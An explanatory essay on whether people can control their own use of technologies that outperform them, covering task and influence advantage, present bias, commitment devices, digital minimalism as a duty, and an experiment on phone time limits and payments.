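# Can people manage their own use of technology that outperforms them?

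## What does it mean to manage a technology that outperforms you?

Self-management of technology is a person's control over their own use of a device or program. Psychologists, economists and researchers in human–computer interaction (the study of how people and software work together) have examined it in phones and social media, and AI assistants such as ChatGPT are a new case. The subject is awkward because many of these technologies outperform the person who has to control them. They can do so in two different ways, and a single model of phone can illustrate both.

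Ruth plays chess against a program on her phone and loses every game. That doesn't mean she plays badly. The psychologist Tom Stafford writes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that the chess app on his own phone plays at grandmaster level, and Prospect's *Escaping checkmate* reports that several phone apps can each outclass the top grandmasters. Ruth plays two games on the train, loses both and puts the phone away. Omar has the same phone, but he uses a video app that doesn't outperform him at anything he is trying to do. He opens it at eleven at night to watch one clip, looks up at half past twelve, and is annoyed with himself, as he was the night before.

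The program Ruth plays has a *task advantage*, meaning it does a task better than its user. Omar faces an *influence advantage*, meaning a technology, or the firm behind it, is better at steering the user's choices than the user is at resisting.

Firms have a motive and the means to build an advantage of this second sort. Many online services are free to use and earn their money from advertising, user data or in-app purchases, so the firm gains when people come back often and stay long. *Ulysses in Cyberspace*, Ulrik Lyngs's 2019 Oxford thesis on tools that help people control their device use, describes the resulting mismatch, in which someone opens Facebook to arrange an event but the firm earns more the longer she stays. The firm can also experiment on her, while she cannot experiment on the firm. It shows two versions of a screen to two large groups of users, records what each group does,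 and keeps the version that does better on the firm's chosen measure. Lyngs notes that designers of recommendation software have tended to go by what people do, even when people say they want something else. In *Stand out of our Light*, James Williams calls this kind of design adversarial because it works against people's pursuit of their own higher goals and values.

Either advantage can exist without the other. A pocket calculator multiplies better than its owner but has no influence over her. A slot machine can keep a player in his seat long after he meant to leave, even though it does no task better than he does. One product can also have both advantages. If the maker of Ruth's chess app adds daily streaks and reminders, those features will give the app an influence advantage over her too, regardless of how well it plays chess.

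Steering people is itself a task, so influence advantage can be described as task advantage at persuasion. The terms are still worth keeping apart because the two advantages take effect at different points. Omar's video app influences his decision to use it, whereas Ruth's program finds its better moves after she has decided to play, and a version twice as strong would not make her play a third game.

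### Deciding, noticing, correcting

Self-management means deciding whether, when and for what to use a technology, noticing when you depart from that decision, and correcting the departure. Ruth, for example, has decided to play a game or two during her commute and to use no computer help in games against friends. If she notices that she is checking a position in the middle of a friendly game, she can correct this by closing the app.

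The parts can fail separately. Omar planned to watch one clip and lost track of that plan for ninety minutes, which is a failure to notice. On other nights he may see that it is a quarter past eleven and carry on anyway, which is a failure to correct. Some people never make a decision at all. Lyngs reports interviews in which American phone owners described filling every spare moment by checking their phones, barely aware that they were doing it.

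People can correct their use after a delay, and by means other than willpower. Most of the people in those interviews had at some point deleted an app once their frustration with it had built up. A person who uses an app for longer than she intended every evening for two weeks and then deletes it has managed her use, though slowly. An observer who watched only the first week would have wrongly concluded that she couldn't. The definition also doesn't require the user to be good at what the technology does. Whether she needs to match its powers of influence is a harder question, and the answer depends on how self-control works.

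### Why minutes of use are a poor measure

Lyngs argues that total screen time is a poor measure of whether people use their phones as they intended, because a phone now carries so many activities. Apple and Google both build tools into their phones to track total time, and tracking it makes some sense, since hours on a device may crowd out exercise, reading or company. But Lyngs gives the example of a person who limits Facebook to thirty minutes a day. The limit is easy to set and enforce, but she wanted to spend less time scrolling through the newsfeed and more time in the group for her local Taekwondo club, and she can keep to the limit every day without doing either.

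Lyngs takes his standard of success from psychological research, which defines self-control as acting in line with one's valued longer-term goals when a momentary impulse conflicts with them. By this standard, a *self-control problem* is use that the person did not want beforehand and does not endorse on reflection. Both conditions must hold. Someone who planned an early night but stayed up messaging an old friend, and is glad of it the next day, has broken a plan but does not have a self-control problem.

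Three cases show how the test classifies people. The first is a retired man who plays online games for five hours a day. He planned his retirement around them, he sees his family, and on reflection he would choose the same again. His hours make him an extreme user, but under the test he has no problem unless he is losing something else he values because of the games.

The second is a woman whose phone use adds up to perhaps twenty-five minutes a day, in scraps of thirty seconds. Each scrap comes in the middle of work she wanted to finish, and she wishes she could stop. Her screen-time report looks excellent. Lyngs describes a survey of smartphone users in which the habits people wished to change fell into two groups, and one of them was this: short, too frequent use, set off by a notification or an urge to look at the news, that broke their concentration on something else. (The other was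 Omar's, the long session that begins with a quick check before bed.)

The third is a shopkeeper who has not added up a column of figures in years. Stafford says the cash register took over a skilled part of the cashier's work, and he cites an economist's argument that this lowers what the work pays. That is a real cost, but the shopkeeper has not failed at self-control, because she decided to let the machine add, has kept to that decision, and does not miss doing the sums. If she had hoped to stay quick at mental arithmetic, the same use of the machine would count as a failure.

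### Where the test gives out

Lyngs acknowledges that the reflective test has limits, because people's answers depend on how and when they are asked. They may prefer different options depending on whether the question is framed in terms of losses or gains, and it isn't obvious at which moment a person's answer reflects what she really wants. He imagines a student who stops late at night to consider whether another episode of her favourite show is worth the lost sleep, and decides that it is. In one version, she regrets it the next morning. In another, she is still content in the morning, and sees only months later that a run of such nights made her miss lectures and kept her from getting a good grade.

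Influence advantage also creates a difficulty of its own. A product that can steer people's choices may, over time, also steer the standards by which they judge those choices, and a user's sincere endorsement is then weaker evidence than it looks. Lyngs discusses a "regret test" that comes from Nir Eyal, who had earlier written a best-selling guide to building habit-forming products. Eyal asks designers whether people would still do what the product leads them to do if they knew everything the designer knows. This is stricter than asking users whether they are happy, because it accounts for what they have not seen, but the question is hypothetical and the designer has to guess the answer.

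Lyngs concludes that a somewhat vague standard is good enough if it gets people asking the right questions, and that it improves on the industry's habit of assuming that people want whatever holds their attention. Accepting that vagueness seems reasonable for adults. The student's case is hard because her judgements conflict, but Omar consistently disapproves of his use before and after it, and on some nights during it.

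The test is much less reliable for children, because it assumes a person who can weigh the long-run effects of what she does. A ten-year-old's sincere endorsement of five hours of gaming a day doesn't show that it is good for her. Lyngs leaves children and young teenagers out of his study for this reason. Judging their use means asking what healthy development requires, a question about values that parents, schools and governments have to answer partly on the child's behalf. Findings about how adults manage their own use therefore can't be assumed to apply in a classroom.

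### Addiction and reliance

People who scroll more than they mean to often say they are addicted, but most of them probably are not in the clinical sense. The World Health Organization (WHO) recognises gaming disorder as a diagnosis, and the criteria in its *Frequently Asked Questions* are strict. The person must have impaired control over gaming, give it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continue or escalate despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair an important area of life, such as family, education or work, and would normally have been evident for at least twelve months. Omar, who is tired on Thursdays, clearly meets the definition of a self-control problem but is well short of a disorder like this.

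Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood compared feeling addicted to Instagram with clinical risk of addiction in research on 1,204 US adults. Anderson told Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that nearly 20 percent of participants felt addicted, while fewer than 2.5 percent met the criteria on a clinical scale for being at risk. The publisher's summary, in Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*, attributes most excessive use to habit. Estimates vary widely when addiction is defined more loosely, and Lyngs lists published figures for smartphone addiction that range from 0 to 38 percent of the population. Gunschera et al. (2026) warn that scales based on the symptoms of substance addiction can classify normal behaviour as an illness because of similar symptoms alone.

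A release at Nature Asia (2025) on Anderson and Wood's study suggests that news coverage of addiction may lead users to overestimate how addicted they are and to think worse of their own use. Anderson thinks people make better choices and feel more in control when they think of their use as a habit. Still, the 2.5 percent doesn't include everyone with a complaint, because a person can be nowhere near a diagnosis and still spend an hour a night in a way she regrets.

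*Reliance* means letting a system's output stand in for one's own work or judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls reliance on AI advice appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that overreliance is a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust, and is typically unintentional.

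That last point separates it from Omar's problem. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI assistant to summarise a judgment, and the summary gets the ruling backwards. She used the assistant as she intended, and her mistake was to believe the answer. Stronger willpower would not have helped her, because she had no urge to resist. One person can have both problems. A student who has resolved to write his own essay, but at midnight asks the assistant to write it, has a self-control problem. If he also hands in the essay without reading it, errors included, he has over-relied on the assistant as well.

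Correctness is only one standard for judging reliance. By that standard, the shopkeeper cannot over-rely on her cash register, because it adds correctly, however much skill she loses. *Offloading Score* (2026) judges reliance by the user's understanding. It compared how heavily people relied on AI with their scores on questions testing what they understood, and treated reliance as excessive at the level where scores fell below 0.33. People who relied more tended to score lower, but the correlation was weak (−0.145), and one cluster of users combined high reliance with high scores. The researchers concluded that appropriate reliance needs a different standard for such users, and that heavy reliance is often still appropriate when people use the tool to learn. How much reliance is too much therefore depends partly on what skill or understanding the person wanted to keep.

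### Two opposite predictions about AI

People who reason from older technologies to AI have drawn two contrary conclusions. The hopeful one starts from chess. Computers have outplayed the best humans for decades, but Stafford points out that more people play chess than ever. He takes this as a sign that activities people value will survive machines that do them better. Francisco Toro, in Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Moment*, calls the history of high-level chess as good a "road map" as any for life with AI, and a surprisingly hopeful one, since the best players trained with the machines and became stronger. Neither essay is about self-control as such. Applied to self-control, the argument is that people have learned to live with a program that outplays them and still choose when to consult it, so they will learn to do the same with AI.

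The pessimistic conclusion starts from people's experience with social media. In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the historian Yuval Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, published a newspaper essay, which Mollman (2023) summarised for *Fortune* in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*. The three writers described the software that curates social media feeds as humanity's "first contact" with AI and the new language tools as the second, and warned that "we cannot afford to lose again." They were mainly concerned with whole societies, with polarisation and with institutions too slow to respond. A similar argument about individuals is that many adults cannot keep their phone use at the level they want, even though the software only selects what to show them, so they will do no better against software that can talk.

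The prediction from chess is based on a technology that is better than its users at a task, and the prediction from phones is based on one that is better at steering them. Each prediction largely leaves out the other advantage AI could have. Stafford is optimistic, but he also sees that AI could steer its users. His main worry about current AI models is that their values come from large corporations with minimal accountability.

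## Must people match a technology to control their own use of it?

Tristan Harris, who co-wrote the 2023 essay on AI and social media, was previously a design ethicist at Google. At a conference in March 2018, he told the audience that when they watch a YouTube video, "a supercomputer is playing chess with your mind" to find the next video that will keep them there. He expected the software to keep getting better at winning. Nusca (2018), in *It's Time for Tech Companies to Build More Humane Products*, also quotes him as saying that a thousand engineers behind every app are trying to keep people using it.

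He didn't set this out as a formal argument, but the chess image suggests one with three premises:

1. The technology is better at steering the user's attention than the user is at resisting.
2. The weaker side of a contest loses.
3. Managing one's own use of the technology is a contest of this kind.

If all three are true, people can't manage their use of a technology that has an influence advantage over them. Omar will then lose to his video app tonight for the same reason that Ruth loses to her chess program.

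The first premise is plausible, and some of the support for it comes from Nir Eyal's *Hooked*, a manual for designers. Aylsworth and Castro's *Is There a Duty to Be a Digital Minimalist?* summarises the manual's four-step cycle. First, the app gets a person's attention, for example with a notification. Second, she opens it. Third, she sometimes finds something exciting and sometimes nothing much, an uncertainty Eyal compares to that of slot machines. Fourth, she puts something of her own into the app, such as a post or a new profile picture, which gives her a reason to come back. The firm repeats the cycle until she opens the app by habit. Angela Duckworth, a psychologist who studies how people succeed at self-control, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Self-Control Strategies Involve Much More Than Willpower, Research Shows* that temptations are arguably cheaper,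 easier to get and more creatively engineered than ever.

The user's ability to resist is also weaker than she may expect. *An Integrative Dual Systems Approach to Digital Self-Control* describes a student who opens his laptop to work on an essay and finds himself on Facebook. He may have opened the site out of habit, without thinking of the essay. Or he may remember the essay and then forget it, because people can keep only a few things in mind at once and the newsfeed displaces it. Even if he remembers it throughout, he may not try very hard to stop. People put more effort into self-control when they expect a larger gain, think they are likely to succeed, and will see the gain soon, so an essay due in two months gives him little reason to make the effort tonight.

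Eyal nevertheless thinks that most people can learn to control their use. In *“Addicted” to Technology?*, an essay on his website Nir and Far, he attributes most overuse to bad habits, as Anderson does, and argues that people who tell themselves they are addicted become passive. He cites a 2015 study of people addicted to alcohol, in which belief in their own power to change often mattered as much as physical dependency. He advises people to switch off unhelpful notifications and learn to cope with the feelings that lead them to pick up their phones. Once they have done this, he writes, the companies can do little about it.

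Eyal's point about passivity fits the account of the student, who would try harder if he thought he could succeed. But a study of alcohol is weak evidence about phones, and Eyal has spent most of his career in video games and advertising, so he isn't a neutral judge. Harris told the same 2018 audience that the word "addiction" hides a lot of nuance. The two men disagree more about whether people or products are stronger. Eyal says people are, which contradicts the first premise, but his advice works even if he is wrong. A woman who switches off her notifications has fewer to resist, even if she is no better at resisting them, and that is a reason to doubt the third premise.

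The second premise is roughly true of chess, where a much weaker player loses nearly every game. People do better against everyday temptation. In-Mind's *Yielding to temptation* cites research in which people failed to suppress a desire that conflicted with their goals about one time in six. That figure covers desires in general, and people may do worse against a well-designed app. Even at one in six, somebody who felt thirty such urges in a day would give in to five. But the weaker side evidently doesn't always lose, and the outcome depends on how strong the desire is compared with what the person expects to lose by giving in.

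### Present bias

Economists explain many lapses by *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now, which leads people to drop earlier plans when it is time to act. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), illustrate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They expect that virtually everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that on April 1 most people would put the work off and do eight.

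They model this by counting present effects in full and multiplying all later effects by a number, β (beta), between 0 and 1. If β is 1, the person has no bias towards the present. Leaving out any further discount for long delays, the value of a choice at the moment of choosing is:

value = effect now + β × (sum of later effects)

Suppose an hour of scrolling gives Omar 6 units of pleasure at the time and 8 units of discomfort from tiredness the next day, and that his β is 0.7. On the day before, the pleasure and the discomfort both lie in the future, so he multiplies both by 0.7 and compares 4.2 with 5.6. The discomfort is still larger, as it was before discounting, so he plans not to scroll. At eleven the next night, the pleasure counts in full but the tiredness is still a day away. Now he compares 6 with 5.6, and he scrolls. He has learned nothing new about scrolling or tiredness, and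 his choice changes only because the pleasure is now immediate.

The result depends on the pull, meaning how much the hour is worth to Omar at the time. The table keeps the cost at 8 and β at 0.7. Its last column shows how much Omar gains if a lock stops him, as he judges it the day before.

| Pull | The day before | In the moment | Cost of breaking a lock that would stop him | Gain from the lock |
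|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Plans not to scroll | Resists (5 against 5.6) | No lock needed | 0 |
| 6 | Plans not to scroll | Scrolls (6 against 5.6) | More than 0.4 | 2 |
| 7 | Plans not to scroll | Scrolls (7 against 5.6) | More than 1.4 | 1 |
| 9 | Plans to scroll | Scrolls (9 against 5.6) | No lock wanted | None |

A lock here is anything that makes scrolling less appealing at the time, by adding effort, expense or embarrassment. At a pull of 7, Omar prefers scrolling by 1.4, so a lock will hold if it reduces the appeal by more than 1.4. A fine that he pays the following week would have to be more than 2, because he would multiply it by 0.7 as well. At a pull of 9, he endorses the scrolling beforehand because 9 is more than 8, so he has no self-control problem.

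Omar therefore has a problem only when the pull is between 5.6 and 8. Just below 8, he prefers scrolling by almost 2.4, so a lock with a penalty of 2.4 for breaking it would hold in every case where he wanted one. That figure depends on the harm from scrolling and on his bias, so it stays the same however skilled the engineers are. If this is a fair picture of temptation, he doesn't need to match their skill.

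This picture may be too favourable to the engineers, though, because it assumes that Omar values the hour as much as he feels pulled towards it. An app might use habit or uncertain rewards to make him want to scroll without making the hour more enjoyable. He might then feel a pull of 9 towards an hour that he values at only 4. He would disapprove of it the day before, and he would need a lock with a penalty of more than 3.4 for breaking it. In that case, better engineering raises the penalty that an effective lock needs, and the limit of 2.4 no longer applies.

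### Foreseeing one's own lapses

Whether Omar sets a lock depends on how he expects to behave. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish "sophisticated" people, who foresee their self-control problems, from "naive" people, who don't. The two types can have the same present bias and differ only in their predictions. If Omar is sophisticated, he knows on Tuesday what he will do at eleven on Wednesday, so he has a reason to prevent it. If he is naive, he expects to keep to his plan, so a lock seems like a needless nuisance.

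People pay for alcohol clinics and join Christmas clubs, which hold their savings until December. This shows that some people foresee their own lapses. O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people mix such foresight with overconfidence about their self-control. For example, someone may repeatedly fail to quit smoking and still predict that she will have the willpower tomorrow.

Foresight can also make things worse if a person has no way to act on it. Suppose Omar has one unseen episode of a series left. Watching it would be worth 6 to him on Thursday, 8 on Friday, and 11 on Saturday, when a friend is coming round. His β is still 0.7. If he is naive, he waits on Thursday because he expects to watch it on Saturday, which is worth 0.7 × 11, or 7.7, to him that day. On Friday he compares 8 with the same 7.7 and gives in. If he is sophisticated, he realises on Thursday that he would give in on Friday.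 Waiting is then worth only 0.7 × 8, or 5.6, so he watches the episode on Thursday for 6, a day sooner than if he were naive and with less enjoyment.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that this can happen when the reward is immediate, as it is with most phone use. When the unpleasant part comes first, as in writing an essay, people who foresee their lapses always do better than people who don't. A lock would change the result in the episode example. If Omar can give his friend the password on Thursday, he will, because 7.7 is more than 6, and he will watch the episode on Saturday.

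### Acting before the contest starts

A password held by a friend is a *commitment device*, a restriction people place in advance on their own later choices. The classic example is Odysseus, or Ulysses, the philosopher Jon Elster's model of rational self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In the version retold in Rutgers University's *New Insights on the Significance of Willpower to Self-Control*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors. He tells his crew to plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, so that nobody will hear him when he begs for release. The Rutgers article raises the question of whether he used willpower or only removed his ability to give in. Either way, he got past the Sirens even though he could not resist their song.

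The economist Thomas Schelling studied more ordinary cases, which he called self-command. He thought a person can manage her own later behaviour much as she might manage someone else's. *A meta-analysis of financial self-control strategies* borrows his description of the methods as "little tricks we play on ourselves." In the interview *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris, 2020), Wiblin, the podcast host, describes using several of them. He says he blocks the Facebook and Twitter newsfeeds on his laptop. He keeps both apps off his phone, and he can't log in there because he doesn't know his own passwords. When he wants to read a particular writer's tweets, he goes to that writer's page, and eventually he reaches the end of them.

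These cases count against the third premise. Wiblin doesn't have to resist the newsfeed in the evening, because he dealt with it earlier, when he wasn't tempted. The comparison with chess is misleading here too, because a player who walks away from the board loses, while Omar gets what he wanted by leaving his phone in the kitchen at ten o'clock.

Duckworth, Gendler and Gross (2016) argue in *Situational Strategies for Self-Control* that impulses tend to grow stronger over time, so choosing or changing a situation in advance may be especially effective. For example, a partygoer can sit far from the drinks, and a student can go to the library without her phone. They suggest that people underrate these strategies because people associate self-control with struggle, and these strategies involve so little of it.

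Later tests only partly support this view. *Self-control and SAT outcomes* surveyed 5,563 high school students about how they made themselves study for the SAT, the American college admission exam. Using strategies predicted more practice and higher scores than relying on willpower did, even after the researchers accounted for earlier test scores. A second survey, of 14,259 students, confirmed the results. But surveys can't show that the strategies caused the higher scores. Some of the strategies were also mental ones, such as reminding oneself why the goal matters, so the comparison was between willpower and planning of any kind.

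*Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption* (Seffen, König and Dohle, 2026) compared early and late strategies in a randomised trial with 156 German students who wanted to eat less meat. For three weeks, one group received daily tips on choosing or changing situations, such as picking a vegetarian-friendly restaurant or taking a meat substitute to a barbecue. A second group received tips for the moment of temptation, such as thinking about the health consequences. A third group received both kinds, and a fourth received only reminders to fill in a food diary. Across all four groups, the share of main meals without meat rose from 59 to 72 percent.

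The students rated the situational tips as more helpful, but those tips did not lead to more meat-free meals than the tips for the moment of temptation. Students who received both kinds increased their meat-free meals more than students who received only one. However, all four groups cut the total grams of meat they ate by similar amounts, including the group that only kept a diary. This suggests deciding to cut down and recording each meal may have caused much of the reduction.

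This result counts against the view that earlier is better, although the trial had limits. The researchers had aimed for 252 students, so they could have missed a small difference. They also gave students advice without changing their surroundings. A student may read a tip about restaurants at eight in the morning and still go to a steakhouse that evening, whereas Wiblin's newsfeed stays blocked even if he forgets why he blocked it.

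Seffen and colleagues also review earlier studies. Some favoured situational strategies for studying, money and food, while others found the two kinds of strategy about equally effective. They point out that one of the favourable studies had compared changing the situation with sheer willpower. When researchers compared it with other responses in the moment, such as thinking about the consequences, they found no advantage in changing the situation. Avoiding a temptation is probably better than relying on willpower, but it is less clear that it is better than every other response.

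Another argument psychologists used to make against relying on willpower was that it runs down with use. In a typical experiment, people did worse on a task requiring self-restraint if they had just done another. *An Integrative Dual Systems Approach to Digital Self-Control* treats this fatigue as real and cites a 2010 meta-analysis. Large replications since that meta-analysis have not supported the theory. In 2016, a team led by Martin Hagger, who had also led the meta-analysis, reported an effect close to zero across 23 laboratories and more than 2,000 people. In 2021, a 36-laboratory project led by Kathleen Vohs also found little or no effect.

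These failed replications weaken the pessimistic idea that an app can use up people's willpower just by tempting them repeatedly. But they used short laboratory tasks and don't rule out an effect of tiredness over a whole day, so Omar may still resist less well at eleven at night than at noon. Leaving the phone in the kitchen makes sense whether or not he does.

### Why a lock may fail

Acting in advance is harder with a phone than it was with the Sirens. Odysseus had no other use for the Sirens, but Omar also uses his phone as an alarm clock and to take calls from his sister. Aylsworth and Castro call smartphones a nearly indispensable part of modern life and observe that many people can't work without encountering the sites and messages that tempt them. In the worked example, Omar gains 2 from a lock when the pull is 6. If the lock also blocks calls and messages worth 3 to him, he is better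 off without it. The problem gets worse as the app improves, because at a pull of 7 he needs a stronger lock and gains only 1 from it.

A narrower lock reduces this problem. Wiblin blocks the newsfeed but can still read an individual writer's page. Setting up such a lock takes time and some technical knowledge, and Tristan Harris objects to leaving people to do it for themselves. He compares it to building a nuclear power plant in a town and telling the residents to buy their own hazmat suits. He still advises people to turn off every notification except those sent because another person wants to reach them. His objection would apply even if every lock worked, because it is about who bears the burden.

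Another difficulty is that the same firm may design both the tempting product and the tool for limiting its use. A firm that earns money from viewing time has a reason to make its time limit easy to dismiss. If having to tap an "ignore" button is a deterrent of only 0.1 for Omar, the limit won't stop him even at a pull of 6, where a deterrent of just over 0.4 would have. He can use a blocker from another company, such as the app Freedom, which Wiblin also uses. The tools built into phones are a mixed case, since Google supplies one of them and also owns YouTube.

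Eyal proposes that the firms, which know how much time each person spends on their products, contact people who spend an excessive amount and ask whether they need help. Representatives of Facebook, Google, Reddit and Snapchat assured him that they were looking into the idea. He says that if the firms don't act soon, such a policy could be the basis of sensible regulation. The firms have a reason to delay, because the proposal asks them to discourage some of their heaviest users. The next section covers experiments on how well existing limits and blockers work.

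People who don't foresee their lapses have a more basic problem, because they set no lock. Those who partly foresee them may set one that is too weak. Suppose Omar's β is 0.7 but he believes it is 0.8. At a pull of 7, he expects to compare 7 with 6.4, so a lock that takes 1 unit of effort to break looks more than strong enough. When the time comes, he compares 7 with 5.6, breaks the lock and keeps scrolling. He might conclude that locks don't work for him, when in fact he needed a stronger one.

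Experience can correct this kind of mistake. A man who has stayed up too late on ten Wednesdays has good evidence that he will do it again on the eleventh, and the phone owners in Lyngs's interviews who deleted an app after weeks of frustration had learned something about themselves. Many people can act before the pull begins, so the third premise is false as a general claim. It is nearly true for people who don't see the lapse coming, or who can't lock the app away without losing something they need.

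### A duty to protect one's autonomy

So far, the reasons for Omar to control his phone use have been about what is good for him. The philosophers Timothy Aylsworth and Clinton Castro argue that people also have a moral duty to do it, which they owe to themselves. Their example is the comedian Esther Povitsky, who says that she buys books and opens them, and then blacks out and finds herself on Instagram. Aylsworth and Castro think that she may be failing morally as well as missing out on reading. Their argument draws on Immanuel Kant and has four steps:

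1. Rational agency, the capacity to set and pursue ends of one's own, has dignity, a value that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes and that nothing else can replace.
2. People must respect whatever has dignity as an end, and never treat it merely as a means.
3. They therefore have an imperfect duty to cultivate and protect their own rational agency.
4. If they have that duty, they ought to become digital minimalists.

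An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt an aim but leaves her free to decide how, and how far, to pursue it. A *digital minimalist*, as Aylsworth and Castro use the term, is someone who uses digital technology intentionally and in ways that don't conflict with her own ends. They took the term from the writer Cal Newport, who wants people to limit their time online to a few carefully chosen activities. Aylsworth and Castro ask for less, accepting any amount of use that is reasonable given the person's aims. They don't ask people to give up smartphones, and they allow that an exercise app with reminders and streaks can help someone pursue a goal she chose for herself.

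Many philosophers doubt that anyone can have duties to themselves. In 1959, Marcus Singer argued that the person to whom a duty is owed can always release the person who owes it, just as a lender can forgive a debt. If Povitsky owed it to herself to read, she could release herself. Aylsworth and Castro reply that she can't waive a Kantian duty as she could a debt, because it requires respect for her rational agency, whose value doesn't depend on what she wants.

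The fourth step is more open to challenge, because it depends on facts about phones. Aylsworth and Castro claim that compulsive use conflicts with people's plans and also weakens their capacity to carry out any plan, by shortening their attention and making it harder to stick to a difficult task. They say this sets phones apart from coffee and cigarettes, because a smoker can keep thinking about a problem while she smokes, but not while she reads posts and watches videos. Much of the evidence they cite links heavy use with poor concentration or lower grades without showing which causes which. If phones take up people's time but leave their abilities intact, the case for a special duty is weaker, although Povitsky would still be failing to do what she planned.

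The duty also makes sense only if people have some control over their use, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But it doesn't require anyone to match the engineers. Because the duty is imperfect, Povitsky could fulfil it by leaving her phone with a friend while she reads. A later book chapter, *The Duty to Promote Digital Minimalism in Ourselves* (Aylsworth and Castro, 2024), describes digital minimalism as a virtue, meaning a robust disposition to do what is morally required, which suggests that a single evening without the phone would not be enough. The duty doesn't set a limit on hours, so the retired man who plays online games for five hours a day, as he planned to, can count as a digital minimalist, provided that the games don't erode his ability to choose something else.

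## How well do people control their use of phones and social media?

Acting in advance helps only the people who take the opportunity to do it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Some got that opportunity through a tool for limiting their own phone use, while others earned money for using their phones less.

The economists recruited people through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not reveal what the study was about. Everyone had an Android phone and installed Phone Dashboard, an app that checked every five seconds which program was on the screen. At the start, participants used their phones for an average of 333 minutes a day. The economists focused on the 153 of those minutes spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

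### Payments and limits

A random quarter of the participants learned that, starting in three weeks, they would earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps. The payments lasted three weeks and tested whether using the apps is habit-forming. If people open an app only for what they get out of it that day, their use should return to normal once the payments end. But if each day's use strengthens the urge to open the app again, three weeks of lighter use should weaken that urge, and use should stay lower for a while.

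Separately, a random 60 percent of participants got a feature that let them set a daily time limit for any app. Using it was optional and unpaid. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some people could extend their time at once, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes first, and some couldn't extend it at all.

The limits were a test for self-control problems. Someone who already uses an app as much as she plans to gains nothing from a limit, so if people set limits and their use falls, they had been using the apps more than they would have chosen in advance.

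| | Payment | Optional limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in use of the six apps | 56 minutes a day (39%) during the three paid weeks | 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks |
| How long it lasted | 19 minutes a day in the next three weeks, 12 in the three after that | Still 19 minutes a day in the final week |
| Time moved to other apps on the phone | None that the economists could detect | 12 minutes a day |
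| Use of the six apps on other devices, by people's own estimate | Down 8 minutes a day | Up 4 minutes a day |

Both tests were positive. The effect of the payment faded over six weeks, as one would expect if the habit slowly returned. The limits had a smaller effect, but 89 percent of people at some point set one low enough to restrict their use, and 78 percent still had one in the last three weeks.

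People got less from their limits than they had planned, though. Based on their earlier use, the limits would have saved them 53 minutes a day across all their apps. Use of the six apps fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because people gave themselves extra time. They then spent about half of the saved time on other phone apps. That may still be what they wanted, since they had limited the apps they most wanted to use less. Someone who swaps Facebook for a language course, for example, has done what she meant to do. But the economists recorded which apps people opened, not whether they were glad afterwards.

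### What people foresaw

The economists also asked participants to predict their own use, and offered a small reward for accuracy. People who had neither the payment nor the limits underestimated their use in the following three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. They underestimated it in every survey, even though the economists had just told them their recent average. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's terms, these people were mostly sophisticated and slightly naive.

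People also predicted the effect of the payment well. On average, they expected it to cut their use by 52 minutes a day, close to the actual 56, and they expected some of the reduction to last after the money stopped. Yet they hardly acted on this knowledge. Someone who knows that use is habit-forming has a reason to cut down before the paid weeks begin, because lighter use now makes it easier to earn the money later. The economists calculated that a person who took full account of this would have cut about 16 minutes a day in the weeks beforehand, but participants cut about 2 minutes a day in the second half of the wait.

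Many people knew themselves well enough to want help limiting their phone use. Offered a choice between cash and three more weeks of the limit feature, participants would give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature, and 58 percent would give up at least something. Before the experiment, however, only 5 percent of the people surveyed had been using any app to limit their phone use. The economists suggest that people may not know about the tools, may find them too easy to get around, or may not lose enough from overuse to bother. The experiment may also have attracted people who wanted limits more than most.

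### From 16 percent to 31 percent

The limits cut use by 16 percent, but Allcott and colleagues' main estimate is that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use. The larger figure comes from a model, in which each hour in the apps has an extra pull at the time that people disregard when they plan ahead. The calculation has three steps:

1. **The size of the pull.** A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes for each dollar. The limits cut use by 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks, as much as a payment of $1.09 an hour would have done. The economists take $1.09 an hour as the size of the pull.
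2. **The effect of habit.** They estimate the strength of habit from how slowly the payment's effect faded. On their figures, if a person uses the apps for one minute a day less and keeps this up, the weaker habit eventually takes off about another half a minute. That half minute takes off a further quarter, and so on, until the total is nearly two minutes.
3. **The total.** The 24 minutes from the limits therefore grow to about 48 in the long run, which is 31 percent of the original 153.

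Roughly half of the 31 percent is therefore projected rather than observed, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that the 24 minutes would grow to 48. If weaker habits were adding to the effect of the limits, the effect should have increased over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues point out this conflict and suggest that habits may respond differently to limits than to money, or that people's motivation to use the limits declined faster than their habits did.

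Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The calculation assumes that the limits removed all of the pull, but people often extended their time. If the limits removed only part of it, the pull was stronger than $1.09 an hour, and other methods gave estimates of up to about $3. The participants were also younger, better educated and more often female than American adults in general, and adjusting for such differences raised the estimate.

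However, the surveys guided people step by step through choosing a limit, and the economists expect the feature would have had less effect without this guidance. The experiment also took place in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when 88 percent of participants said they were using their phones more than before. The effect of the limits stayed fairly steady as the pandemic went on, but it might have been different in an ordinary year.

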